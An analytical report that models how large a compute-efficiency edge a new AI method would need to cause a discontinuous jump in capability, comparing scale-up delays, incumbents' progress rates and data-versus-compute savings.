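# How large an efficiency edge a new AI method needs to cause a jump in capability

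## What an efficiency edge is, and what counts as a jump

The strongest AI systems of 2026 belong to one paradigm, a family of methods that share a basic way of learning. Developers train a very large transformer, a type of neural network, to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This takes an enormous amount of computation, and some researchers suspect that a different kind of method could learn the same things with far less. An efficiency edge is the size of that saving. With an edge of 10, the new method needs a tenth of the computation that the best current methods need for the same result. Such a method might make the best available AI jump ahead of its past trend. It might instead only steepen the trend, or only match what the old methods can do by then.

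The difference matters because governments, safety researchers and rivals get little warning of a leap but have time to react to a gradual change. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, links leaps to the chance that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else.

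In this report, the incumbents are the leading labs working in the current paradigm, and the challenger is whoever first develops the alternative. The challenger may well be a team inside one of those labs.

### Counting progress in compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese outlet 机器之心 cites an Anthropic co-founder as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Pretraining, the text-prediction stage, once made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Labs now also use a lot of compute for later stages and for generating training data, so pretraining compute alone predicts a model's capabilities less well than it used to.

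A scaling law is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that links compute to performance. Researchers usually measure performance by pretraining loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as compute C grows, roughly as L = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where L₀ is the floor that loss approaches and a and b are constants for a given method. If b is 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining gap to the floor. Equal proportional gains therefore require equal multiples of compute, so people in the field count compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. An increase of 2 OOMs is a factor of 100. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs can forecast from loss how strong a model will be after pretraining.

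It also makes compute a handy unit for improvements that have nothing to do with buying more chips. Suppose method A reaches a certain score with 10²⁵ operations and method B reaches the same score with 10²⁴. B's compute-equivalent gain over A is then 10. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned the idea into a procedure:

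1. Train a model the old way on an amount of compute C and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model that uses the new technique at the same C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old way would have matched the second model.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 is the least reliable because usually nobody has run the old method at exactly C′. Davidson and colleagues often settled for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold.

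Effective compute is the compute that a fixed older method would need to match a system's performance. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, expresses it as the efficiency gain times the training compute. If a lab replaces method A with method B, which is ten times as efficient, and still uses 10²⁵ operations, its effective compute is 10²⁶ operations in A's terms. If it also uses five times as many operations, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁶.

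A compute-equivalent gain holds only for a particular pair of methods, a particular test and a particular scale. The test can matter a great deal. When Davidson and colleagues looked at InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, they put the gain above 3,900 for following instructions, above 130 on some other language benchmarks, and at nothing on many more. Scale matters because a new method can do two things to the compute–performance curve. It can shift the whole curve sideways, which gives the same gain everywhere, or it can change the slope. Where a change of method makes the curve steeper, its gain grows with training compute, and it counts as a scale-dependent improvement. So a gain of 10 in a small experiment need not be a gain of 10 in a frontier training run. (And if the old method could never reach some score at any budget, the ratio has no finite value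 at all.)

The efficiency edge is the challenger's compute-equivalent gain over the incumbents' *current* methods. For example, if a start-up's method needs 100 times less compute than a recipe published a few years ago, but the incumbents have since cut their own compute needs tenfold, the edge is 10.

### Jumps, bends and skipped ranges

People use the word "discontinuity" for at least three different events.

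A jump is an advance from one public system to the next that is worth a stated number of years of progress. That number is the size of the advance divided by the yearly rate of progress before it. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later, a new version reaches 800. The 200-unit advance is worth 100 years of progress, and AI Impacts subtracts the five years that passed to get a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once has not made a jump.

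AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years' progress "substantial" and one of a hundred years "large". These thresholds suit ships and explosives better than AI. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that a year of overall AI progress is equivalent to about 15 times more effective compute, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). At that pace, a ten-year jump would take 12 OOMs, a factor of a trillion, whereas an advance of 2 OOMs equals about 1.7 years. A jump of two or three years is therefore already very large in AI, and a claim that there will be "a jump" means little without an estimate of its size.

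A bend is a lasting rise in the rate of progress with no jump. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI models complete with about a 50% success rate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the estimated doubling time of that length fell from seven months to about three and a half, which raised yearly growth from 3.3-fold to roughly tenfold. This speed-up counts as a bend only if it lasts. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that it may come from labs quickly scaling up reinforcement learning until it catches up with pretraining. If the speed-up ends there, progress returns to its old rate, less than a year ahead of where the old trend would have put it.

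When an unusually good system first appears, nobody can tell whether it is a jump or the start of a faster trend. AI Impacts generally waits for the third data point before it recognises a faster trend.

A skipped range is a range of ability that no available system ever occupies. For example, AI would go from "not useful for research" to "better than any researcher" without ever being a middling research assistant. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects the opposite. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, he says that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years.

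Whether a jump skips a range of capability depends on how wide the range is. Redwood Research supposes, for illustration, that AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers. A jump worth three years of progress that starts just below the median would skip that range, while a one-year jump would land in the middle of it. If the trend is steep enough and releases are far enough apart, the public could see AI skip a range without any jump.

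Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in 2024, and their arrival fits some of these headings but not others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress before and after on four measures. Three were best described by a one-off rise in performance followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth, an index built from unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed neither change, though it had just a year of earlier data. Capability also did not skip a range. On a capability index in Anthropic's data, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and its later reasoning model o3 scores 149, but o1 came between them at 142.5, and three successive Claude Sonnet models scored 130, 133 and 140.

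### Why the choice of measure matters

Those index scores come from the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which lists them alongside each model's pretraining loss. Such an index puts models and tests of differing difficulty on one numerical scale, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the technique. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, one of the larger advances of the decade, but their losses are almost the same, at about 0.902 and 0.904. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and that stage begins after pretraining loss is measured. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3, at 0.876, but a worse index score, at 137.

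In 2026 the reverse happened, when loss began to fall faster but two broad capability indexes showed no such break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to figures that OpenAI published for its own models. The logarithmic loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, and that progress in this skill can change test results while loss barely changes (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The break could also be partly an artefact, a worry raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) doubts this but grants that OpenAI measured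 loss on a small set of text.

Usefulness can rise sharply when accuracy improves only slightly. If a job has 50 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the job 36% of the time. At 99.5% a step, it finishes 78% of the time, and people start to rely on a tool they didn't trust before. The software developer Willison (2026) had this impression of two models from November 2025, which were only incrementally better than their predecessors but tipped "across an invisible capability line" beyond which much harder coding problems became feasible.

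AI Impacts argues that value should usually be smoother than technical performance. If developers know that crossing a threshold will pay off hugely, they will spend more to cross it, until the extra cost offsets much of the gain. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious jump in destruction per dollar. The argument requires developers to see the threshold coming and to have a way of spending towards it, and neither is assured for a method that hardly anyone is working on.

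The number of accelerations one sees also depends on whose progress one plots. On a broad capability index, the industry's frontier began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, but the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that this change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar factor only in late 2025. A reader who follows whichever lab is in front could easily count two accelerations, even though each lab had only one.

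### What outsiders can see

Labs choose when to release models, and their timing can make steady progress look like a jump or hide a real one. The break in OpenAI's loss figures may be partly due to timing. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that the company's president described the model behind the break as two years of research paying off at once, after a long period in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. If that is right, much of the drop is overdue progress, which AI Impacts' subtraction would discount.

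Secrecy can make gradual progress look like a jump. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well above the company's best public model. If Anthropic released only the November model, its customers would see one big step where its staff had seen three smaller ones.

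Even privileged access for assessors is of limited help to the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic then redacted most of what the assessors had found most informative. The headline that reached the public, in the words of AP (2026), was that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the assessment's graph and found that a jump at the Mythos model family, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, fits the points about as well as the bend that the headline suggests.

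### Three quantities

Whether a new method causes a jump depends on its efficiency edge, the scale-up period, and the incumbents' rate of progress. The scale-up period is the time from the first sign that the method works to the first system trained with it at large scale. The incumbents' rate of progress is how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute they add each year. Incumbents keep improving while the challenger scales up, and their gains shrink the edge. A lab that can start a large run within three months would therefore keep much more of a 100-fold edge than a university group that needs three years to find money and chips and to fix everything that breaks at scale. During those three years, the incumbents may also learn of the method and adopt it themselves.

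## How large the edge must be: a worked model

This report uses a simple model of its own to calculate the rate at which these three quantities trade off against one another. The model treats each quantity as one fixed number, which none of them really is, but it is good enough to tell a plausible jump from an implausible one.

### The formula

Systems are measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute above the incumbents' best system today. If incumbents gain g OOMs a year, their best system will be gT OOMs above that starting point after T years.

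The challenger's method is e orders of magnitude (OOMs) more efficient than today's methods, so an e of 2 is a 100-fold edge. The challenger releases its first public system after a scale-up period of T years and trains it on a share s of the compute that incumbents use for a top system today. The new system is then e + log₁₀(s) OOMs ahead of today's top systems. With equal compute (s = 1), its lead is e OOMs, and with a tenth of the compute, its lead is one OOM smaller.

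So on the day it appears, the new system leads by e + log₁₀(s) − gT. A year of progress is g OOMs, which means that a jump worth N years takes a lead of at least gN. Moving the other terms to the right-hand side gives the edge that the challenger needs:

e ≥ g(N + T) − log₁₀(s)

The edge must be at least the sum of the jump itself (gN), the incumbents' gains while the challenger scales up (gT), and the challenger's shortfall in compute. A year of delay raises the required edge by the same amount as an extra year of jump. The incumbents' gains during the delay don't count towards N, so N is a surplus over the trend, like the discontinuities that AI Impacts calculates.

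A "year of progress" here means a year in which labs keep adding chips and researchers as fast as they did before. Redwood Research defines the phrase the same way, because AI progress has needed ever larger inputs to hold a roughly steady pace. A two-year jump is therefore more progress than labs would make in two years with today's staff and budgets.

### What a one-year jump takes

Redwood Research's 2025 estimate of about 15-fold a year gives a g of 1.2. Suppose a challenger has as much compute as the incumbents use today and needs a year to scale up. For a one-year jump, it needs an e of 1.2 × (1 + 1) = 2.4, a factor of about 250.

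An edge of 250 would let a developer match a frontier training run that costs about $185 million for about $740,000. These figures are for a run of 10²⁶ operations and follow Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* in assuming that Nvidia H100 chips perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 30% utilisation and rent for $2 an hour.

| Challenger | Edge needed for a one-year jump | Cost of matching a 10²⁶-operation run with that edge |
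|---|---|---|
| Incumbents' present compute, three months to scale up | about 32× | $5.9 million |
| Incumbents' present compute, one year | about 250× | $740,000 |
| 1% of that compute, one year | about 25,000× | $7,400 |
| Incumbents' present compute, one year, incumbents twice as fast (g = 2.4) | about 63,000× | $2,900 |

Cutting the scale-up period from a year to three months reduces the required edge eightfold. The required edge also rises in proportion to any shortage of compute, so a challenger with a hundredth of the chips needs a hundred times the edge. If the university group that needs three years also ends up with 1% of the incumbents' present compute, it would need an edge of about six-million-fold for a one-year jump, and 400,000-fold just to match the incumbents at that date.

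The doubled pace in the bottom row raises the required edge in two ways. It makes the delay count for more OOMs, and it makes the jump larger, because a year of progress means a year at the pace just before the jump. If the jump is measured in old, slower years and only the delay runs at the new pace, the required edge is 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6 OOMs, or about 4,000×. Both measures are legitimate. The table's measure shows how unusual the event would look by the standards of its day, while the alternative is closer to how much more capable the AI would be.

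A ten-year jump, which takes 12 OOMs at this pace, is out of reach even for a challenger with full compute and no scale-up period. Even without knowing much about learning algorithms, we can doubt that a trillionfold edge is possible, because it would shrink a run of 10²⁶ operations to 10¹⁴, which a single H100 at its rated speed would finish in a tenth of a second.

The formula can be rearranged to give the jump that a known edge would produce: N = (e + log₁₀(s))/g − T. At g = 1.2, each OOM of edge adds ten months to the jump, and each month of delay subtracts one. A 10-fold edge therefore cannot produce a one-year jump, however short the delay. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o and finds that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10 on three tests of science and mathematics.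 With no delay, the formula converts that gain into ten months of progress on those tests, and presumably less on tasks where long reasoning helps less.

Two refinements lower the edge that some challengers need. The first is that s can exceed 1, because it is a share of the compute incumbents use today, and more chips will be available after a year of waiting. Epoch AI put the growth of frontier training compute at about 4× a year in 2025. A team inside a leading lab that takes a year to scale up could then train on four times today's compute, which lowers the edge it needs for a one-year jump from 250 to about 63. Of the incumbents' 15-fold yearly gain, a factor of four comes from compute that the in-house team also gets, so only the remaining factor of nearly four, from better methods, reduces the team's edge.

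The other refinement accounts for delayed releases. If incumbents withhold their best models for three months, the best public system is 0.3 OOMs behind the true frontier. A challenger that releases immediately can make a one-year jump over the best public system with half the edge, about 126 instead of 250. Three months of that jump come from the incumbents' delay, not from the new method.

### Overtaking from below

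In the scenarios so far, the challenger's first public system is already ahead when it is released. A new method could just as well become public while it is still worse than the one everyone uses, and improve from there in public.

In that case the best available AI comes from the incumbents until the two lines cross. At the crossing the lead is zero, so there is no jump. What changes is the slope. From that day the best public system improves at the challenger's own rate, r OOMs a year, instead of g. (If r is no greater than g, a challenger that starts from behind never catches up.)

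The edge determines how long the bend can last. A challenger with an edge of 100 matches the incumbents when it has 1% of their compute. It can then keep growing faster than they do, by buying or borrowing chips, until it has as many as they have. By then it leads by the full 2 OOMs. The lead widens by r − g OOMs a year, so the bend lasts e/(r − g) years, where e is the edge in OOMs at the moment of crossing. This assumes that both sides improve their methods equally fast, so the edge stays constant.

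With g = 1.2, r = 3 and e = 2, the best available AI improves at 2.5 times the usual pace for about 1.1 years. Then the challenger's fast growth ends, and the pace returns to 1.2 OOMs a year, but 2 OOMs above the old trend. This puts the best AI 1.7 years ahead of the old trend, the same lead that an instant jump would have produced.

A different r spreads the same gain over a different period:

- At r = 2, the bend lasts two and a half years at 1.7 times the usual pace.
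- At r = 12, a tenfold gain every month, it lasts about ten weeks at ten times the usual pace.

A bigger edge thus makes the bend longer but not steeper. The steepness depends on how quickly the challenger can raise money, get chips, and fix what breaks.

Ten weeks is shorter than the interval between many labs' major releases, so the r = 12 case would look like a jump to the public, but the r = 3 case would not. If the r = 3 challenger releases a system every four months, each is one OOM better than the last, while incumbents gain 0.4 OOMs between those releases. If one of the challenger's systems is just short of the frontier, the next can be at most 0.6 OOMs past it, which is six months of progress at the incumbents' rate. Outsiders who plot the challenger's results could also anticipate the crossing, because a challenger that starts 2 OOMs below the frontier, with the same r and g, takes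 1.1 years to reach it.

Reasoning models offer a real value for r. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage. At that rate, compute for the stage grows 1,000-fold a year, which gives an r of 3. This is growth in the compute for one part of training, not in the effective compute of the whole system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the field was at a "crossover point", where a new paradigm was "early on the scaling curve and therefore can make big gains quickly". He wrote that spending $1 million on the stage instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains.

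Epoch AI also worked out when such growth would have to stop. It estimated that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had used about 6 × 10²³ operations for the reasoning stage of its model R1, which scored about as well as o1. The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶ operations, about 2.2 OOMs more. If reasoning training grows by 3 OOMs a year and the largest runs grow by 0.6 (a factor of four), the gap closes in about eleven months. Reasoning training can then grow only as fast as the total compute a lab can give to training. Epoch AI expected this growth to slow within a year or so, and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

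With an e of 1, the 10-fold gain measured for early reasoning models, the bend should have lasted less than seven months. It seems to have lasted longer: the steeper trend that Epoch AI found for reasoning models was still running in April 2026, well over a year after o1. This is probably because the 10-fold figure described the first, lightly trained models, and the method produced much larger gains once labs spent more on it and got better at it. But reasoning training may not explain the whole slope. Labs also began to use more compute on each answer over the same months, and the measures that show the steeper trend rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

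### When the incumbents adopt the method

In the formula, the small, secretive team that people worried about a sudden jump often picture is poorly placed to cause one. Even if its edge is enormous, its s is tiny, and every month it spends raising money and assembling a cluster counts against it.

An incumbent that learns of the method can switch its existing data centres from the old method to the new one. Its s is then 1, and its scale-up period can be as short as a single training run. With an edge of 100 and a four-month run, the jump is 2/1.2 − 0.33, or about 1.3 years of progress. A secret challenger with the same method and the same four months, but 1% of the compute, would produce a system four months behind the frontier. It would need an edge of 10,000 to match the incumbent's jump.

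A published method can therefore cause a sharper jump than a secret one run on little compute. The best available AI depends on who gets furthest first among everyone who knows the method. Suppose an outside group needs two years to build a system on the scale of today's largest, but its idea leaks after six months. If incumbents then take four months to build theirs, their system appears ten months after the idea, and an edge of 100 still gives a jump of ten months' progress. If the group had kept the idea secret for the full two years, its system would have come out four months behind the best AI available by then.

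This fits a more general argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which separates two effects of an efficiency gain. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer gets more performance for the same spending. In the paper's example, the developer with the most compute reaches a dangerous new capability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it only after a further efficiency gain, when the largest developer is already well beyond it. The example assumes that every developer has the better method. If only the smaller developer has it, that developer can reach the capability first, but only if its efficiency edge is larger than its disadvantage in compute.

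The size of a jump is a bad guide to how much power it would concentrate in one place, and that concentration is one of the main reasons to care about jumps. If three incumbents read the same paper and start similar runs in the same month, the public sees AI suddenly advance by more than a year of progress, but no lab gains much on the other two. If one large lab uses the method in secret, the jump is the same size, but that lab gets the whole lead.

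The history of reasoning training suggests that an incumbent would not put its whole training budget into a new method at the first attempt. The labs had the chips for large runs, but their early runs were small. DeepSeek's reasoning stage took about 20% as much compute as the pretraining of the underlying model. Nvidia's took under 1% for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and Microsoft's took under 0.01% for Phi-4-reasoning, although those two companies could first train on worked examples from existing reasoning models. Labs also need a large and varied supply of hard problems to train on, and Epoch AI notes that the experiments to find out what works may cost far more than the final run.

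If the first system gets a tenth of the compute, an edge of 100 and a four-month run produce a jump of six months instead of sixteen. The rest of the gain arrives in later releases, as a bend in the trend. Commercial pressure also favors a smaller first jump, since a lab whose system already beats its rivals' products will want to sell it before it has finished scaling up. So sixteen months is close to the largest jump that an edge of 100 can produce at this pace.

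### If the edge is not constant

Some edges change with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives the example of the transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM network grows with scale. The e in the formula is the edge at the size of the system that the challenger releases. Suppose a method is 10 times as efficient in the laboratory and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. With four OOMs more compute, its edge is 160. A one-year jump after a six-month scale-up requires an edge of 63, so the method would produce one even though its laboratory edge is too small. The laboratory edge needed for a jump is therefore lower if the edge grows with compute and higher if it shrinks.

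A steeper curve can also produce a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If each tenfold increase in compute under the new method were worth a thousandfold increase under the old one, the ordinary fourfold yearly growth in training compute would be worth a factor of 64 in the old terms, or 1.8 OOMs instead of 0.6. If better methods kept adding their usual 0.6 OOMs a year, total progress would be 2.4 OOMs a year, twice the old pace, for as long as the curve held and compute kept growing at the same rate.

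Edges also change with time. The formula assumes that everything incumbents learn during the scale-up period counts against the challenger, but some of it will help the challenger too. Cleaner data and faster chip software, for example, may work equally well for both methods. If every improvement carried over, and the challenger's compute also kept up with the incumbents', the challenger would lose no ground during the scale-up period. A one-year jump would then need an edge of only about 16, which is one year's progress at this pace and therefore the minimum. Incumbents may also shrink the edge by copying the part of the new method that fits easily into their own. If that part accounts for a factor of 10 out of 100, the remaining edge is 10, which is too small for a one-year jump.

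### If early versions are weak

A method's first working version is rarely its best. If the mature method has an edge of 1,000 but the first version that works at scale has an edge of 10, that first version gives a jump of six months, assuming full compute and a four-month run. If researchers then take two years to find the remaining factor of 100, they add one OOM a year to the usual 1.2, and the best available AI improves at about 1.8 times its old pace during those two years. Had the full edge of 1,000 been available from the start, the jump would have been more than two years.

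Weak early versions therefore turn most of a jump into a bend, but only if someone releases them. A method with an edge of 10 and a hundredth of the incumbents' compute makes a worse product than the ones people already have, so its developers may have no reason to sell it. They could keep working in private until the method is mature, and then the public would see the whole gain at once. Developers would have a reason to release the method early if it can be combined with existing models, because even a weak version might then improve a product that already sells. Early versions are more likely to stay in the laboratory if the method has to start from nothing.

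### If incumbents speed up

The 15-fold estimate dates from 2025, and METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic has doubled suggests that the estimate is now too low for at least that company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speedup could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

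METR measured performance on well-defined tasks and did not measure effective compute. If one nevertheless applies the same multiples to g, a challenger with the incumbents' present compute and a one-year scale-up period faces these requirements:

| Incumbents' pace compared with before | Edge for a jump of one year at the new pace | Edge for a jump of one year at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 440× | 330× |
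| 1.4 times | 2,300× | 760× |
| 2 times | 63,000× | 4,000× |
| 2.9 times | 9 million× | 48,000× |

Uncertainty about the incumbents' pace alone changes the required edge by a factor of more than a hundred, even with the old year as the yardstick. Being confident about how large an edge would cause a jump therefore requires being confident about g.

The edge a challenger needs depends heavily on why incumbents are speeding up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance with research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, and adds that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, Lifland, Halstead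 and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that in 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. If forecasts like these are right, a challenger that needs two years will have to overtake incumbents who may by then be moving many times faster than today.

But a challenger can use AI researchers too. If AI researchers double the incumbents' pace and also halve the challenger's scale-up period, incumbents still gain 1.2 OOMs during the scale-up, at 2.4 OOMs a year for six months instead of 1.2 OOMs a year for a full year. A jump equal to one year of progress at the old pace then still requires an edge of 250. Acceleration raises the required edge mainly for challengers who can't get the best research models, or whose delays come from work that AI researchers can't speed up, such as building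 a data centre.

### If the old paradigm has a ceiling

Suppose instead that the incumbents progress at half the usual pace, so g is 0.6. A challenger with full compute and a one-year scale-up then needs an edge of only 16× for a one-year jump. The requirement falls partly because the incumbents advance less while the challenger scales up, and partly because the jump is measured in years of progress, which are now smaller. If the jump is measured in years at the old pace, the requirement is 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 OOMs, or 63×, which is about a quarter of the original figure.

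As g approaches zero, measuring an advance in years of prior progress stops being useful, because any advance equals a great many years. If the old method can never reach some ability, adding OOMs to the incumbents' budget doesn't help them reach it, and even a slow, poorly funded challenger eventually gets past them. In that case, the size of the jump in the best available AI depends on how good the challenger's first public system is. A team that releases its system as soon as it passes the old method's ceiling causes a small jump followed by a new trend, while a team that scales up first causes a large jump.

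## Advantages in data compared with advantages in compute

The worked model takes an advantage in compute as its input, but many hopes for a different kind of AI depend on an advantage in data. A child learns to talk from far less language than a chatbot trains on, so a better method might need far fewer examples. A saving in data can be equivalent to an equally large saving in compute, a much smaller one, or none. A standard formula for pretraining loss is enough to distinguish these cases.

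### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.
- D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- E is the floor, the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can predict text completely.
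- A/N^α is the penalty for a limited model. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the penalty for limited data, with B and β in the same roles.

The name comes from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained to test its findings.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model sees fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by setting the slope of the loss to zero, which requires α·A/N^α to equal β·B/D^β. The published exponents, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, are fairly close, so model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10²⁶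 operations.

### When each example teaches more

Suppose a new method learns m times as much from each token and uses no more compute per token. The data penalty becomes B/(mD)^β. With N parameters and D tokens, the new method reaches the same loss as the old one does with N parameters and mD tokens. The old method therefore needs 6N·mD operations, m times as many as the new one. This holds for every N and D, so the new method's best loss on a compute budget C equals the old method's best loss on mC, which makes a 100-fold data saving of this kind a 100-fold compute edge.

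To get the full benefit, the developer has to change the size of the model. With m = 100, an unchanged budget and roughly equal exponents, the best model is ten times larger and trains on a tenth as many tokens.

Incumbents already make gains like this by improving their data. Epoch AI suggests that most of the measured progress in AI software may come from better data (such as filtered web pages and synthetic text aimed at important tasks) rather than better algorithms.

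Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, makes a method look better than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used 3% of the compute that went into the teacher, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. Somebody has to build the teacher first, so distillation helps followers more than it helps the leader. A challenger who reports a huge reduction in data should therefore show that the method still achieves it without text written by frontier models.

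### When the saving costs extra compute

Suppose the method learns m times as much from each token but uses k times as much compute per token. To reach the same loss, the old method needs 6N·mD compute and the new one needs k·6ND, so the compute edge is m/k. If k equals m, there is no compute edge, and if k is larger, the new method saves data but uses more compute than the old one.

Repeated passes over the same text are the simplest example. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured the value of a repeated or paraphrased token relative to a fresh one, on a scale from zero to one. Training on such a token takes as much compute as training on a fresh one, so repetition can at best match fresh text for the same compute. The total benefit also levels off. By their fitted formula, endless repetition gives a model with 600 million parameters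 and 20 tokens per parameter the equivalent of about four more datasets. A 7-billion-parameter model, well beyond the sizes they tested, would get about one and a half.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, in which the model also trains on a copy of each passage with random tokens blanked out. This roughly doubles the compute per step and helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The compute edge is then 1.3/2, or about 0.65, so the method wastes compute for anyone who can still get fresh text.

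Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for much larger savings. They allowed themselves only 200 million tokens of web text but as much compute as they liked. The usual approach, repeating the data and enlarging the model, eventually made the loss worse because the models memorised the text. Two changes helped:

- They raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Their best single model then did as well as the standard recipe would with 2.09 times as much data.
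- They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each brought the saving to 3.75-fold.

The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

The 3.75-fold saving in data took a lot of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the data, as the team's rule of thumb implies for models of that size, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. By the Chinchilla figures, the same compute could train a model on more than 20 billion fresh tokens, while the ensemble got the equivalent of 750 million.

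In a successor paper, *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with even less text, training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. They saved many snapshots during each training run, taught each snapshot partly from the one before, and combined the snapshots' predictions. The data saving over a public baseline was about 12-fold after 256 total passes through the text and 12.9-fold after 960, so almost four times the compute added very little. The longer version used at least 10²¹ operations, enough to train on nearly 60 billion fresh tokens. With a budget of only four passes, four models trained for one pass each did much worse than one model trained for four.

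Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, estimate how much compute it takes for ensembles to become worthwhile. With 100 million training tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, some 7,000 times what the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule would use for that much text.

The cleanest test of whether a method that saves data also saves compute comes from *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on synthetic patterns, such as nested brackets, before real text. Adding this synthetic stage on top of the normal training budget helped models with 50 or 100 million tokens of real text, but the benefit was gone by a billion. When the synthetic stage had to come out of a fixed budget, it never did better than using the whole budget for real text, even if that meant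 repeating the same 100 million tokens many times.

This changes when fresh text runs out. If only U tokens exist, the old method's data penalty can't fall much below B/U^β, however large the model. Even a method with a compute edge below 1 can then reach losses that the old method can't reach with any amount of compute.

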